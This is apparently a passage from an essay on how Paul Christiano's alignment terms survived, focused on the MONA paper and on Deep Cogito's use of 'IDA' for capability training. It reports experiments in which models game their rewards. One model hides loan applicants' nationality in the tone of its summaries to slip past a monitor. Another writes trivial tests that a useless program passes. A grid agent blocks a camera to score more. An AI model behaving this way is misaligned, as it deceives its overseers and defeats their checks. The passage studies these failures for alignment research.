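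One of their three experiments concerns loans. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrites an invented loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based only on the rewritten text. A second copy of the model, which doesn't learn, monitors the rewriting and penalizes any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow gives the right decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality gives it every time. A model that scores well above 70 per cent must therefore have got information about nationality past the monitor.

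Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It scored almost perfectly, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the model's summary made this sound like a very low level of debt. When the teacher was English, with the same figures, the summary warned that she had very little money to spare. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply.

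Under MONA the model scored about 70 per cent, and changing the nationality made almost no difference. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards but credited them to different steps, and each was run five times. In ordinary training, a hinting summary that leads to a correct decision gets some of the credit for that decision. If a plain summary leads to an average reward of 0.7 and a hinting one to 1.0, training favours hints. With MONA, the summary gets only its own score, and plain and hinting summaries score about the same.

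Filan noticed that a tie of this kind is a weak defence. In an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA, he discussed another of the experiments, in which a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A model that writes trivially easy tests can pass them with a useless program. Filan argued that if easy and thorough tests earn the same score, the model's behaviour depends on its initial tendencies. Lindner replied that the model that scored the tests probably scored thorough ones higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness and validity, and that a human judge would be similar. He said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. An accident in the loan experiment supports Filan's point. The researchers once reversed the monitor's signal by mistake, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model under ordinary training still encoded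 nationality in secret. They think the model already tended not to mention it openly.

Another experiment shows why the overseer must not look at outcomes. The researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and based the approval on whether that decision was right. The agent soon learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, and the copy acted on it.

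An overseer who only imagines outcomes can still approve a bad plan. In Filan's example, an AI that makes chemicals could make one that would leave him feeling woozy and generous. He imagines himself giving it a good rating later, so he approves of it now. The danger is greatest when a judge can foresee the good rating but not the bad reason for it. A judge who foresees neither will not reward the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thought a judge was less likely to foresee only the rating than to foresee both or neither, but agreed that it could happen, for instance if the approval came from a prediction market.

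Most surveys of scalable oversight cite the 2018 amplification paper for the loop, but Farquhar and colleagues cite *Approval-directed agents*, with its original date of 2014, for a similar idea of approval that they formalize and test. Their reference list contains three other works that Christiano wrote or co-wrote, but not the amplification paper. In *MONA*, a blog post about their paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also write that they drew on Christiano's proposals for approval-directed agents.

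In the comments on the blog post, one of the paper's authors said the idea came from Christiano or his blog, and from a colleague, Jonathan Uesato, who had probably got it from Christiano. The commenter who had asked knew the idea as "process-based supervision" and had learned it from Holden Karnofsky, who he believed had learned it from Christiano. Approval direction thus survived outside IDA partly by word of mouth and under more than one name. Someone outside those circles would have needed to find the 2014 essay.

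MONA does not show that approval direction can permanently do without amplification. It can't stop an agent from misleading the overseer within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with scalable oversight. They don't advise using MONA on today's systems, because they think the risks from those systems are still limited. Another commenter suggested that the judges could be copies of the agent with more time to think, "something like IDA", so that the judges would improve as the agent did. An author replied that a human overseer, or perhaps a language model, would be enough for the fairly weak agent the commenter had in mind. Amplification therefore returns as an optional part, as the older names would have led a reader to expect.

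### Three learners without a family name

Christiano's term "act-based agents" covered the approval-directed agent, the imitation learner and the narrow value learner. IDA included close equivalents of all three as options for distillation, but not the shared name. Hubinger's 2020 survey separates them. It includes one version of amplification for imitation and another for approval, but the nearest relative of the narrow value learner is a different proposal called "narrow reward modeling", in which a model learns what people want in one domain and an agent pursues it there. "Narrow" now meant limited to one domain, whereas Christiano had usually meant limited to someone's near-term aims.

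Byrnes keeps the term "act-based" but uses it more narrowly. He writes of "act-based approval-directed agents", shortens this to "approval-directed agents", and leaves out the other two kinds of act-based agent.

The three can still give different answers to the same request, as they did with Maya's trip to Lisbon. In the setting of the MONA loan experiment, a narrow value learner that looked for whatever predicts repayment might rely on nationality, unless it also understood that the lender objects to using it.

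Without a family name for the three learners, it is easy to overlook the options between copying people and training on outcomes. Lindner told Filan that he thinks of a spectrum with imitation at one end, training on outcomes at the other, and approval of single steps somewhere between them. This reconnects the imitation and approval learners but leaves no obvious place for the narrow value learner.

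"Myopic" comes closest to replacing "act-based". In Hubinger's sense, it covers both a model that tries to match HCH and one that tries to win approval for its current answer. But it describes only how far ahead a system looks. A trading program that maximizes its profit on the next trade is myopic, even though it doesn't serve anybody's preferences about its actions.

The word has also acquired two meanings. In MONA it describes the training, while in Hubinger's survey it describes the resulting model. Farquhar and colleagues warn in their blog post that an agent might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its future selves to a plan. MONA's training doesn't reward that but doesn't rule it out, so myopic training could still produce an agent that isn't myopic.

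There are strong reasons not to regret losing the term "act-based". Christiano could not say exactly what set act-based agents apart, or at what point serving a person's preferences becomes pursuing a goal, and the three learners fail in different ways. With MONA, researchers can instead measure the number of steps over which training adds up the rewards.

The third MONA experiment varies this number. An agent moves around a grid and gets 1 point for each block it pushes into a hole, minus 0.01 for every step. The designers want it to push in just one block, and a camera ends the game when it sees a block go in. But the agent can push one block in front of the camera and then get both blocks into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps, for example, it earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and if the route that blocks the camera takes 25 steps, it earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. An agent that adds up rewards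 over enough steps will prefer to block the camera. An agent that considers one step at a time gets −0.01 and no approval for blocking the camera, so it doesn't block it.

The researchers found that longer horizons made the trick more likely, but that the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the overseer's approval was less accurate. When approval was poor, the agent failed with a short horizon and cheated with a long one. This is a toy problem, and the horizon at which cheating begins will differ from task to task. But it shows that engineers can turn the difference of degree that troubled Christiano into a setting they choose and test, which is more useful than the lost name.

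### Keeping good intentions and gaining ability

In 2016 Christiano used "benign" for the property that an agent should keep and "capability amplification" for the operation that makes it stronger. Cotra's essay required both distillation and amplification to preserve alignment, but the name "iterated distillation and amplification" leaves out that requirement. Nguyen noticed in 2020 that the phrase, in its ordinary sense, describes a way of training that needn't be safe. By 2025 a company was using the phrase to describe its products.

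On 8 April 2025 Deep Cogito, an AI company, released a set of language models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the summary of *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), the company says it trained them with IDA, which it calls "a scalable and efficient alignment strategy for general superintelligence". It also claims that each model beats the best open models of its size on most standard benchmarks. The summary still uses the word "alignment", but it gives no condition that a round of training has to meet, and its evidence concerns ability.

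According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, the model uses extra computing power to find better solutions, then learns to produce the improved reasoning directly, and the cycle repeats. The article calls this a feedback loop for growth in capability. Arora, the company's chief executive, presented the method to journalists as a novel alternative to training on human feedback and compared it to AlphaGo's self-play. Christiano had made almost the same comparison in 2017.

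Cotra wrote the central step of the loop as A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where H is a person. In VentureBeat's description, the step is closer to A ← Distill(Amplify(A)), because computing time has replaced the person. This may not matter for mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, but it matters a great deal for the city's fifty-year water plan. A model that thinks for longer may argue better for its plan, but nobody in the loop can object to the plan's purpose. In Christiano's version, the person was the source of the good intentions that each round had to preserve.

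Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (31 July 2025) introduced four more models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. The company wrote that it was extending IDA by scaling up the model's "intelligence prior". The model learns from the results of its own reasoning over repeated rounds, so it doesn't have to rely only on searching longer when someone asks a question. This also fairly describes how AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict its own search, but it covers only growth in ability and doesn't address intentions.

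The name also reached forecasters. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds increasingly capable AI systems. Knowt's study notes on the scenario, also titled *AI 2027*, list "IDA scaling" among the events of March 2027 under the heading "Algorithmic Breakthroughs", next to "neuralese", a form of machine reasoning that isn't in human language. The heading suggests that IDA serves there as a cause of faster progress, but the notes are secondhand and too brief to settle whether the scenario requires each round to preserve alignment. Neuralese would make Christiano's version harder to carry out, since an overseer can't easily question a system about reasoning that nobody can read.

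Because of these uses, a customer who knows that IDA began as a safety proposal may wrongly infer from the name that a model trained with "IDA" is safer than others. A researcher may also mistake good benchmark results for support for Christiano's proposal, when they support only the claim that such a loop can add ability, as AlphaGo Zero's loop did.

Deep Cogito can reply that it uses the words literally, since its loop is iterated, distils and amplifies. *Expert iteration*, which the 2018 paper named as the closest earlier method, had no alignment condition either. Christiano also wanted his method to compete with ordinary training, so it had to increase ability. On this view, the alignment condition belonged to his research programme and not to the mechanism, and the company dropped nothing that the name contained. That is a reasonable defence of the phrase, but it doesn't justify calling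 the mechanism an alignment strategy without the alignment condition.

Hubinger's survey provides terms for distinguishing the two. He evaluates each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment, *training competitiveness* (whether a leading developer could use the training method without losing its lead) and *performance competitiveness* (whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI). He requires both alignment and competitiveness because doing nothing is perfectly safe but helps nobody. Benchmark scores like Deep Cogito's are evidence about performance, but not about outer or inner alignment.

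This is probably the most harmful of the four losses. Researchers who confuse imitation with approval can look up Hubinger's labels, and the idea of approval direction reappeared in MONA. But people who choose a model based on its maker's claims about "IDA" are unlikely to read either.
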